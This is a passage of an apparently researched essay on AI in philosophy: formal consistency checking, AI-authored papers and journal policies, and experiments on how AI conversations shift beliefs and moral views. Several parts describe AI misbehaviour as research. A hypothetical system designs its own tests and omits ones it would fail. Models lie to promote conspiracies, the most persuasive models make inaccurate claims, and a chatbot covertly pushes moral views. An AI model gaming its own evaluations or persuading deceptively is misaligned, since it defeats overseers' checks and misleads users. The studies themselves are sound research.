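Someone who compared the claims two at a time would never find the conflict. The problem gets worse with longer lists. Ten claims form 45 pairs but 1,023 groups of one or more (2^10 − 1), and any group of three or more could contain a conflict that doesn't appear in any pair.

A program doesn't have to test every group. It can start with all ten claims, and if they are consistent, every smaller group is too. If they conflict, it removes one claim and tests the rest. If the rest still conflict, it leaves that claim out, and otherwise it puts the claim back. After doing this for each claim, it has a group that conflicts only when all its members are present. This takes 11 tests and finds one conflict, though the list may contain others.

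A language model could look for conflicts between claims by reading them, but it might miss one or invent one. A more reliable method is to have the model translate the claims into formal logic and have separate software test them. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype system for doing philosophy that checks formalised arguments with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

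The weak point is the translation of claims into formal statements. Suppose the third claim only means that a child's future happiness gives people *a reason* to have the child, which other reasons could outweigh. The three claims would then be consistent, because people can have a reason to do something without having a duty to do it. A model that translated "reason" and "duty" with the same symbol would report a conflict that doesn't exist. If it used two symbols for the same idea, it could miss a real conflict. Cooper and colleagues make a similar distinction about voting rules. There is a definite answer to whether a set of formal rules is inconsistent, but whether a formal rule captures what people mean by fairness is open to argument. The philosopher therefore has to check that each formal statement matches what they meant.

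Even with a perfect translation, the tool can't determine which claim to drop. Logic shows only that at least one of the three is false, and giving up any one of them removes the conflict. One philosopher might reject the third claim because nobody is harmed by never existing. Another might accept a weak duty to have happy children. Choosing between these responses requires weighing how convincing each claim is, as philosophers do when they seek reflective equilibrium.

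When a philosopher's claims conflict, a tool could suggest the change that preserves the most claims, but this is a poor guide to the truth because a consistent set of claims can be entirely false. If nine false claims rest on the same prejudice and conflict with a tenth that is true, the smallest change would be to drop the true one.

### What philosophers think of AI's work

Philosophers' opinions of AI may not match how they rate its writing. For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues interviewed a group of 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students each year from 2023 to 2025, though a few missed a year or dropped out.

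In 2023, most participants were unfamiliar with generative AI and strongly resisted it. One called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024, most accepted it as a tool for limited jobs, such as sorting different philosophers' definitions of the sublime. By 2025, they had more fundamental objections. They thought AI was good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but denied that it could understand philosophical problems, on the grounds that it has no life in which those problems arise. One participant complained that, when challenged, the AI repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory.

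Each year, the participants also rated answers to philosophical questions without knowing who or what had written them. Eleven professors wrote the human answers, and a single model wrote the AI answers. The scores are out of 5.

| Year | Model | Average AI score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

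In 2025, the AI answers scored higher on all six qualities the participants had chosen to measure. The gap was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6). The participants had said in interviews that AI lacked originality, so either they were wrong or their ratings didn't capture what they meant by the word.

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the published version of the study, which argues that the participants didn't update their beliefs as AI improved. A less cynical explanation is that working with AI made them think harder about what philosophy involves. Weinberg suspects both are partly true.

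The ratings are limited evidence of philosophical ability. The raters were few and included students, and the statistical analysis was unfinished in the 2025 version of the study. Raters may also have recognised the AI's style. Writing a good answer to a set question is also much easier than contributing to research.

### How much published philosophy involves AI

In November 2026, Max Noichl estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published that year involved some AI assistance (Noichl 2026, *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*). He ran papers from two respected journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two large online archives through MELD, an open-source AI detector.

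MELD gives text a score, and the user chooses the score above which text counts as AI-written. Noichl used papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT's release, to set a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of human writing. If that rate still holds, false alarms would account for only about one of the 12 percentage points.

The result still depends heavily on the detector and the threshold, as Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today’s Philosophy Journals?* (2026) stresses. A stricter threshold would flag fewer papers. Pangram, a commercial detector, reports wrongly flagging only one text in 10,000, but checking a paper with it would have cost about $5. Noichl suspects that MELD is worse than Pangram at recognising the newest models, which could make the estimate too low. He also counted any text that had gone through an AI model, so the 12% includes papers whose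 authors only used AI to translate or polish their own words.

A detector that is accurate enough to estimate a trend can still be too inaccurate to justify accusing an author. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees not to put manuscripts through detectors, because the results may be unreliable and uploading a manuscript may breach confidentiality. Noichl likewise says he is not trying to judge individuals.

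AI writing may be more common in the sciences. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg 2026) reports an estimate that 29% of the science and engineering dissertations filed in the United States in 2026 contain AI writing. This estimate is hard to compare with the figure for papers, because it covers students' dissertations and the figure for papers uses its own detector and threshold.

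Noichl's estimate is also a poor measure of how many philosophers use AI for research, because it relies on detecting AI-written text. A philosopher could find sources with PhilLit, test a draft against a model's objections and check the argument for contradictions, but still write every sentence without help.

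## Can philosophical research be automated?

AI systems can already write publishable philosophy under close human direction. But according to *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier 2026), there are no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem. At least two projects are trying to automate most of the research process, from developing arguments to reviewing and revising them. What they could achieve depends partly on how good AI becomes and partly on whether the point of philosophy is to find answers or to have people work them out.

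### Pensatura and "philosophy on demand"

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros argued in 2021 and 2023 that philosophers should help develop AI for their own field. They focused on AI that supports human philosophers and set aside systems that could do substantial philosophical work themselves, because these seemed further off. Clay now thinks they underestimated the pace of progress. The two have since moved into industry and built Pensatura, a prototype of the kind of system they had set aside. It currently covers philosophical questions about AI research, but they want it to become general.

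One of Clay's examples is an AI laboratory that has to decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own tests. Pensatura would handle such a question roughly as follows:

1. It splits the work into AI tasks. Some investigate sources, while others develop arguments, examine objections or put together an overall answer.
2. It records each argument as a set of premises, a conclusion, and a "support claim" about how the premises together support the conclusion.
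3. It lets other tasks defend or attack the support claim, just as they can defend or attack a premise.
4. It checks formalised arguments with the proof checker Lean, and uses other software to assess probabilities.
5. It keeps the record, so that a later inquiry can reuse an argument, challenge it or add to it.

For example, an argument might start from the premise that the research system passed its tests and conclude that the laboratory can let it run experiments unsupervised. The support claim would be that passing these tests makes bad behaviour unlikely. Someone could accept the premise and still reject the support claim, because a system that helps design its own tests might leave out the ones it would fail. Recording the support claim separately makes it easier to see that the laboratory needs new tests and that rechecking the old results won't help.

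Lean could check a stricter version of the argument. If the laboratory adds the premise that every system that passes these tests is safe to run unsupervised, the conclusion follows logically, and Lean can confirm it. But any doubt about the original inference is now doubt about the added premise, which Lean can't assess. This limits what proof checking can do for philosophy even when the translation into formal logic is perfect, because philosophical proofs are often short and people disagree about the premises. Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, and the hard part is the proof.

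Pensatura also stores the sources behind each interpretation of a philosopher, along with rival readings, and separates what the philosopher argued from later improvements. This might answer part of P.D. Magnus's argument in *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (News For Wombats, 2026) that philosophy written by and for language models would lose the discipline's concern with its own history. Philosophers read what Descartes wrote to understand him, whereas a language model's output reflects its training text as a whole and may not preserve anyone's exact words. A link from each reading to the original passage would at least let a scholar check that reading.

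Clay and Ontiveros call their goal "philosophy on demand", meaning philosophical judgment that is very good and fast enough to affect a decision. The laboratory would get an answer stated only as strongly as the arguments allow. It might learn that the test results justify letting the system choose experiments but not letting it change its own tests. Clay hopes to serve policymaking and medicine eventually. A member of the Ohio committee could then ask for the best available account of moral standing in the week before a vote, instead of waiting for philosophers to agree.

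This takes a lot of computing power. Pensatura already uses about 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day, and Clay expects that to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. It is less clear how to tell whether the answers are good, and Clay's post is partly an appeal to philosophers to help decide what would count as success. People can inspect the recorded reasoning, but a client who needs an answer within days can inspect only a little of it, so the risk of epistemic misalignment remains.

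### The Unfinishable Map

The Unfinishable Map has produced more philosophy, but its starting assumptions are fixed. *Agentic Philosophy Through Adversarial Self-Review* (Southgate, 2026) describes it as a continuously running system that writes and revises its own collection of articles. A program assigns each automated session to writing, reviewing or maintenance. Several kinds of review, including pessimistic and optimistic ones, check for logical gaps, unsupported claims and contradictions.

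In about two months, the system ran roughly 3,000 sessions and produced 505 articles, 238 research notes and about 1,300 review reports. The reviews caught invented citations, repeated misattributions and articles that contradicted one another, and later sessions corrected them. Southgate reports that a single pass had left these errors in. Repeated review seems worth the extra computing power, but the number of errors caught doesn't show how many remain. Because the system reviews its own work, it may miss the same errors when reviewing as it does when writing.

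Everything the system writes must be consistent with five commitments of dualism, the view that the mind is not entirely physical. The system can work out what dualism implies and defend it against objections, but it can't conclude that dualism is false, however good the objection. A person seeking reflective equilibrium could give up any of the five commitments. Southgate points out that the same software could start from different commitments, so someone could build a physicalist version and compare the two. A person would have to choose between them, or a system like Pensatura that lets later inquiries challenge earlier ones.

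### A journal article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the text, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. The journal named Goldstein as the author, and the acknowledgments mention Claude.

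On August 13, Goldstein explained the experiment on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He said he wanted to discover "new, important truths" and believed using AI well leads to more of them. According to Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, the journal's editor thought it reasonable to ask whether such articles need more prominent disclosure, and hoped readers' arguments would inform a future policy.

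The journal banned AI-authored content 11 days later. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes associate editor Seth Lazar's reasons. He argues that journals identify talented researchers as well as spreading new knowledge, and that although people can share knowledge in many other ways, they have few other ways to show that they are good at producing it.

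The case shows that an expert working with Claude can produce an article that a leading journal will accept. Goldstein chose what to argue and caught mistakes, so the case doesn't show that Claude could have written it alone. The editors may also have had reasons to accept the article besides its quality, because they saw publication as an experiment.

AI getting better at philosophy would, if anything, strengthen Lazar's argument for the ban, because an excellent article would then be weaker evidence of its author's talent. Goldstein disagreed. In a comment that Leiter Reports quotes, he wrote that "AIs can now do philosophy" and that researchers have a duty to use every resource that helps them produce the best work.

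Other journals have chosen different rules. *Ethics* requires authors to disclose which AI tools they used and how, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS 2026) would rather be too strict than too lenient while philosophers disagree about AI, and it forbids referees to use AI to formulate their reports. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that editors from many leading journals will meet at New York University in April 2027 to discuss a common approach. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the announcement, doubted that such a large and varied profession could or should coordinate, and preferred that smaller groups try different policies.

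### The AI Philosophy Competition

Goldstein's article is only one case, and a contest now under way should provide more. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, want to measure AI's philosophical ability "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*.

Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. Goodsell and Thornley allowed some human guidance but required AI to do most of the writing and entrants to explain how they produced each essay. The judges, who include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other well-known philosophers, will announce the results at the end of January 2027. The top three prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 set aside for creative methods. Forethought is funding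 the competition.

The essays will give philosophers something concrete to argue about, but the ranking will be harder to interpret. The contest has no human-written essays for comparison, so the winner could be the best of a weak field. An entrant could also generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three. A strong essay would then show that AI can sometimes write good philosophy, but its success would depend partly on the human who recognised it. Entrants' accounts of how they worked may show how often this happened.

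They may also show whether special methods for AI philosophy are worth developing. One reader of the announcement hoped the winners would find general ways to improve AI's philosophical ability that would still make a difference in five years, but predicted they would mostly find fixes for current weaknesses that AI companies would remove anyway.

### Philosophy that improves with spending

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, expects AI to drive a large share of philosophical research even if the models get no better. He agrees with sceptics that language models often write terrible prose and dwell on minor technical points, and that a philosopher may have to guide one so closely that it hardly seems worth using. But he thinks these failures matter less for work that doesn't require good prose or great originality.

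Strohmaier starts from the fact that philosophical questions depend on one another. For instance, an answer in metaphysics may rely on a theory of meaning, a theory of knowledge and some physics. No philosopher can follow every such connection. AI agents could look for relevant claims in other debates, translate published theories into formal logic and search for counterexamples on a scale no human team could match.

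More spending would tend to bring better results, because there is always another counterexample to look for or another version of a theory to test. In this sense, philosophy would become "capital-intensive". A philosopher with a large computing budget could investigate questions that an equally able colleague couldn't afford to.

Strohmaier thinks AI has enough ingenuity for this because it has already produced new results in mathematics. OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematical results two days before his essay appeared, which strengthens that premise. But a mathematician can usually verify a counterexample, while philosophers often disagree about whether they have found one. Suppose a theory implies that it is sometimes right to punish an innocent person. Some philosophers would say that this refutes the theory, and others would accept the conclusion. If a machine found 10,000 such cases,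 they could disagree about each one in the same way.

Strohmaier accepts part of this point. He expects the most progress in areas where people can verify results, such as decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief). In other areas, he thinks AI could still examine thousands of possible positions and help establish which ones a person could hold after weighing everything. People would still have to choose among those positions.

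### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

*Publishing Robots* (Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, *Inquiry*, February 2025) argues that the main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread significant contributions. It concludes that journals should publish AI-written papers that make such contributions, a policy that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* later rejected. To limit the downsides, at least one human would have to sponsor each AI manuscript.

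They reject the objections that their proposal would crash the academic job market, discourage people from doing philosophy and violate justified publishing norms. Lazar's argument that journals have a second purpose, which an AI-written paper can't serve, challenges their starting point. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) proposes a compromise, a separate journal for AI-assisted work with compulsory disclosure. Goldstein opposes confining such research to niche journals.

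Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has a different reason for wanting journals to reject AI-written papers. According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he thinks human authorship is evidence about the quality of the evidence in a paper. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it, but readers have to decide what to read before they know whether the argument is sound. Suppose that one in five papers by experts is worth careful study, and one in 50 papers by AI is. A busy reader has good reason to start with the experts, even if one of the AI papers is excellent.

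Schwitzgebel adds that approving a text is very different from writing it. An expert who writes a sentence has to choose each word, and those choices reflect knowledge they may not be able to put into words, but the same expert may let an approximate word pass when reading Claude's version of the thought. This would apply even to someone who checked every line. Schwitzgebel doesn't want to ban all use of AI in philosophical writing, however.

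One reader who had experimented with Claude said they used to assume that a difficult passage by a human made sense and was worth the struggle, but they had no such confidence in difficult passages by Claude.

The philosopher Dale Miller replied that Schwitzgebel's argument works better for unpublished drafts than for journals, because publication in *Ethics* is already strong evidence that a paper is worth reading, and the author's identity adds much less. Another commenter answered that papers vary greatly in quality even at the top journals, so it still helps to know that a good philosopher wrote one. Miller agreed, but doubted that this favours an unknown human over an AI.

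Eli Alshanetsky accepted that an expert's choice of words has value but objected to making human authorship a condition of publication. Nobody can reliably verify human authorship, so editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own hunches. This would favor authors with trusted names and undermine anonymous review.

Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on the claim that human experts think better than language models. If AI-written papers became better on average than experts' papers, the same reasoning would favor starting with the AI-written ones. His argument is a good reason for caution now, but it may not remain one. Lazar's argument would still hold after such a change.

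### What is philosophy for?

The question behind these disputes is whether philosophy exists to increase collective knowledge and understanding or to improve the people who do it. Goldstein and Clay mostly have the first aim in mind. In his introduction to Clay's post, Daily Nous editor Justin Weinberg questioned both the idea that philosophy is about answers and the drive for "philosophical efficiency".

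The philosopher Dan Kaufman is much more hostile. In a post on Leiter Reports, he argues that philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths", because philosophers have disagreed about every major question for thousands of years and theories they thought they had refuted keep returning. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science, so it matters who has an idea and how they express it. He also doubts that software without feelings or perceptions could help anyone understand beauty or obligation. If he is right, a machine can produce papers indefinitely without making philosophical progress.

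One commenter replied that philosophy seems to make no progress only because the questions it settles move to other fields. Philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms and whether living things need a designer, but these questions now belong to the sciences. The same commenter counted the rejection of slavery as lasting moral progress. Another commenter warned that a moral consensus can collapse, and doubted that philosophers deserve the credit for the consensus against slavery.

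Philosophy could also make progress without settling its main questions. In the same discussion, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero argued that philosophers accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and why. For example, behaviourists held that to be in pain is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Hilary Putnam's imaginary "super-Spartans", who feel pain but never show it, are a problem for that view whichever theory of mind is right. Jimenez-Cordero thinks AI will excel at this work because much of it is trying objections to a claim until one succeeds. Strohmaier's plan would do this on a larger scale.

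The BJPS policy sets a more demanding goal for philosophy, which it describes as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not merely at producing truths. A correct theory that nobody reads adds a truth but doesn't improve anyone's understanding. An AI could still contribute by finding the theory and explaining it well, but people would have to come to understand it at their own speed.

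Those who think philosophy should improve its practitioners have the strongest reason to resist automation. Weinberg (2026), in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*, reports that the philosophers at Trinity College in Connecticut voted unanimously to forbid students to use AI for any purpose in their courses. According to the department's policy, philosophy trains people to reason, communicate and live ethically, and AI undermines all of this. One commenter on Kaufman's post similarly argued that an AI can explain why an act is wrong, but people who work it out themselves may also start to treat others differently.

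This argument applies better to education than to research. A student who hands in Claude's essay has missed the point of the exercise. A researcher's work also has readers, who may benefit from a good theory even if the researcher learned nothing from writing it. People could also keep doing philosophy for its own sake after machines got better at it, as they do with chess. But another commenter on Kaufman's post pointed out that even if philosophy aims at truth, the value of working something out may outweigh the time that AI saves.

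Suppose Pensatura produced a correct theory of moral standing. If philosophy aims at true answers, the work would be finished, as long as people had good reason to trust the theory. If it aims at understanding, the work would continue until people understood why the theory was right, which could take years. If it aims to improve the people who practise it, the theory would achieve nothing until they argued with it themselves, and it might do harm by leading them to think they no longer needed to.

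The Ohio committee member has a use for all three. Relying on the right answer may be enough for the member to vote well. Defending the vote to constituents who distrust the machine would require understanding the reasons. And when the next bill raises a question that the theory doesn't cover, the member will need to be able to think it through.

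## Does talking with an AI change people's considered beliefs and moral views?

Short conversations with AI can change people's factual beliefs, political opinions and moral judgments, and some changes last for weeks or months. The best evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, where researchers can check whether people ended up closer to the truth. On moral questions, researchers can usually measure only how much people's views changed and in which direction.

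### Conspiracy theories

Many psychologists doubted that evidence could do much to change the minds of committed conspiracy believers. Most earlier corrections had modest effects, and a common explanation was that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs that facts don't address. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) considered the simpler explanation that the corrections hadn't been compelling enough or hadn't answered believers' own reasons.

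Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model turned this into a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it over three rounds. Afterward, they rated the statement again. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

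Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory they discussed with the AI fell by about 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the other 0.8% as misleading.

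In June 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the study's data. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis didn't apply the screening criteria as the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed in September. Its main analyses include 2,044 believers and still show a reduction in conspiracy belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

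Similar conversations have also weakened beliefs that are more political. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking to the AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's information or to their values.

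ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a study in which fact-based conversations also made people more favourable towards Jews. Correcting a false belief changed an attitude that partly rested on it, which is a small step from changing factual beliefs towards changing values. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the method can work on theories that are still emerging, so it may not need a long-established body of evidence.

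### Why the conversations work

The AI might persuade people because it has good evidence, seems neutral, or is patient and polite. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose belief in their chosen theory initially averaged about 82 out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
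|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Instructions tell the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI may not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The AI could still tell people that their theory was false, but it had to rely on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

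A second experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in a control group that discussed pets, firefighters or American medicine. A third group read a single message from the AI that answered their particular reasons, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. After subtracting the control group's change, that is an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on having a conversation.

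The AI's apparent neutrality or politeness might still matter somewhat, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. Most participants became less sure of their theory without rejecting it. In the second experiment, average belief after the standard conversation was 65.9, still on the "true" side of the scale. Of those who had started on that side, 23% crossed to the other.

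AI can also mislead people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. Half the time the AI argued against the theory, and half the time it argued for it, with permission to lie. It could substantially raise or lower average belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People who talked to the misleading version found it more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards.

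This weakens the evidence Finnveden cited in 2024, which suggested that AI was significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. Truth still had some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguing for one, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for one. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

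### Political persuasion and accuracy

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Opinions moved 9.4 percentage points on average compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Among participants who talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

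A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The messages therefore had about 71% and 66% of the effect of a conversation, close to the 79% in *Just the Facts*. Human experts don't seem to do better than AI in text conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

Hackenburg and colleagues tested what made some models more persuasive than others:

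- **Information.** Telling a model to use many facts and pieces of evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
- **Training.** One method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. It raised the effect of openly available models by 2.3 points, enough for a small model to match or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.
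- **Size.** Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- **Personal details.** Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points.

AIs that appealed to the user's own moral values were less persuasive than AIs simply told to be as persuasive as possible. As with conspiracy theories, people responded mostly to what looked like evidence. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

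The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an AI checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use a lot of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded people most moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims they produced were inaccurate.

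The models were persuasive because they made many claims, probably not because some of those claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. Models seem to make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims quickly. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people could check while talking.

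A developer who trains a reflection assistant by rewarding it when users change their minds may unintentionally make it less truthful. Requiring accuracy would help with factual claims, but much less with moral arguments, which can be one-sided without containing anything false.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

Most early experiments on moral advice used the trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which would kill the stranger. In the milder "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person.

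For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 US residents one of its answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", and asked for the participant's own judgment.

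In the footbridge dilemma, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge when ChatGPT advised it, and 25% approved when ChatGPT advised against it. The effect was about as large when participants thought the advice came from a moral adviser. Most didn't notice the influence, since 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments participants said they would have made also tended to match the advice.

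The size of the effect is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. These people may have paid more attention to the advice than the others. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so it shows how much judgments differed between people given opposite recommendations, but not how far either recommendation moved people from their own view.

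Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They removed ChatGPT's argument for some participants to test whether the argument had convinced people or the verdict alone was enough. The analysis covered 1,269 people.

| Advice attributed to | Does it include an argument? | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push |
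|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| A moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| A moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no significant difference. People who followed ChatGPT's advice didn't consider it much of a moral authority either, rating it below 3 out of 6. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable and that any advice gives them an easy way out.

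Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, like whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. In the first study, participants trusted human advisers more than AI but found both equally persuasive. In the second, participants used an AI that had given them either sensible or irrelevant advice earlier in the session, and the quality of that earlier advice made no difference to the AI's influence.

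The third study compared advice that came with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They consider this a poor way to take moral advice, because a person who adopts a verdict doesn't gain the understanding that comes from weighing the reasons.

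Experiments on this question have had mixed results. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations with reasons influenced moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people, and recommendations without reasons had less effect. In interviews, many participants described the AI as intellectually superior and free of emotional bias, so they may have been responding both to the reasons and to the AI's reputation for reasoning well.

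### Conversations that push a moral view

A person who takes advice on one dilemma may not have changed their general moral outlook. To measure changes in that outlook, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave two versions of GPT-4o opposite moral principles. One was deontological and argued from moral rules, such as the rule against killing. The other was utilitarian and argued from overall consequences.

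The researchers scored participants' moral inclinations on 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the harm leads to a much better result, so utilitarianism and deontology conflict. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to be worthwhile, so both theories reject it. A person's utilitarian score is the rate at which they reject harm in the second set minus the rate in the first. Their deontological score is the rejection rate in the first set divided by one minus the utilitarian score.

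Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where the theories agree and six of the ten where they conflict. Their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and their deontological score is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. With two scores, researchers can detect when people become more utilitarian without becoming less attached to rules, which they would miss if they simply counted verdicts.

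In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. Talking to the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores and left their utilitarian scores about the same, while the utilitarian chatbot did the reverse. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

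The lasting differences suggest that people weren't just agreeing with the chatbot to get through the conversation. But they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Participants also rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the death penalty. Talking to the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and the higher scores were associated with less willingness to vote for any of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

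Since the policies come from both left and right, participants don't seem to have moved towards either side. Lyu and colleagues think that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing become warier of endorsing anything new. This is plausible, but the result depends on a statistical model in which the change in moral scores causes the change in policy views. The experiment can't establish this because it only randomised which chatbot people talked to.

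*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If users absorb some of a chatbot's outlook, a company could slightly shift many people's moral views through an ordinary software update, without meaning to.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could make the same people judge some acts more leniently and others more strictly. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral discussion. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above the middle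 of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below the middle.

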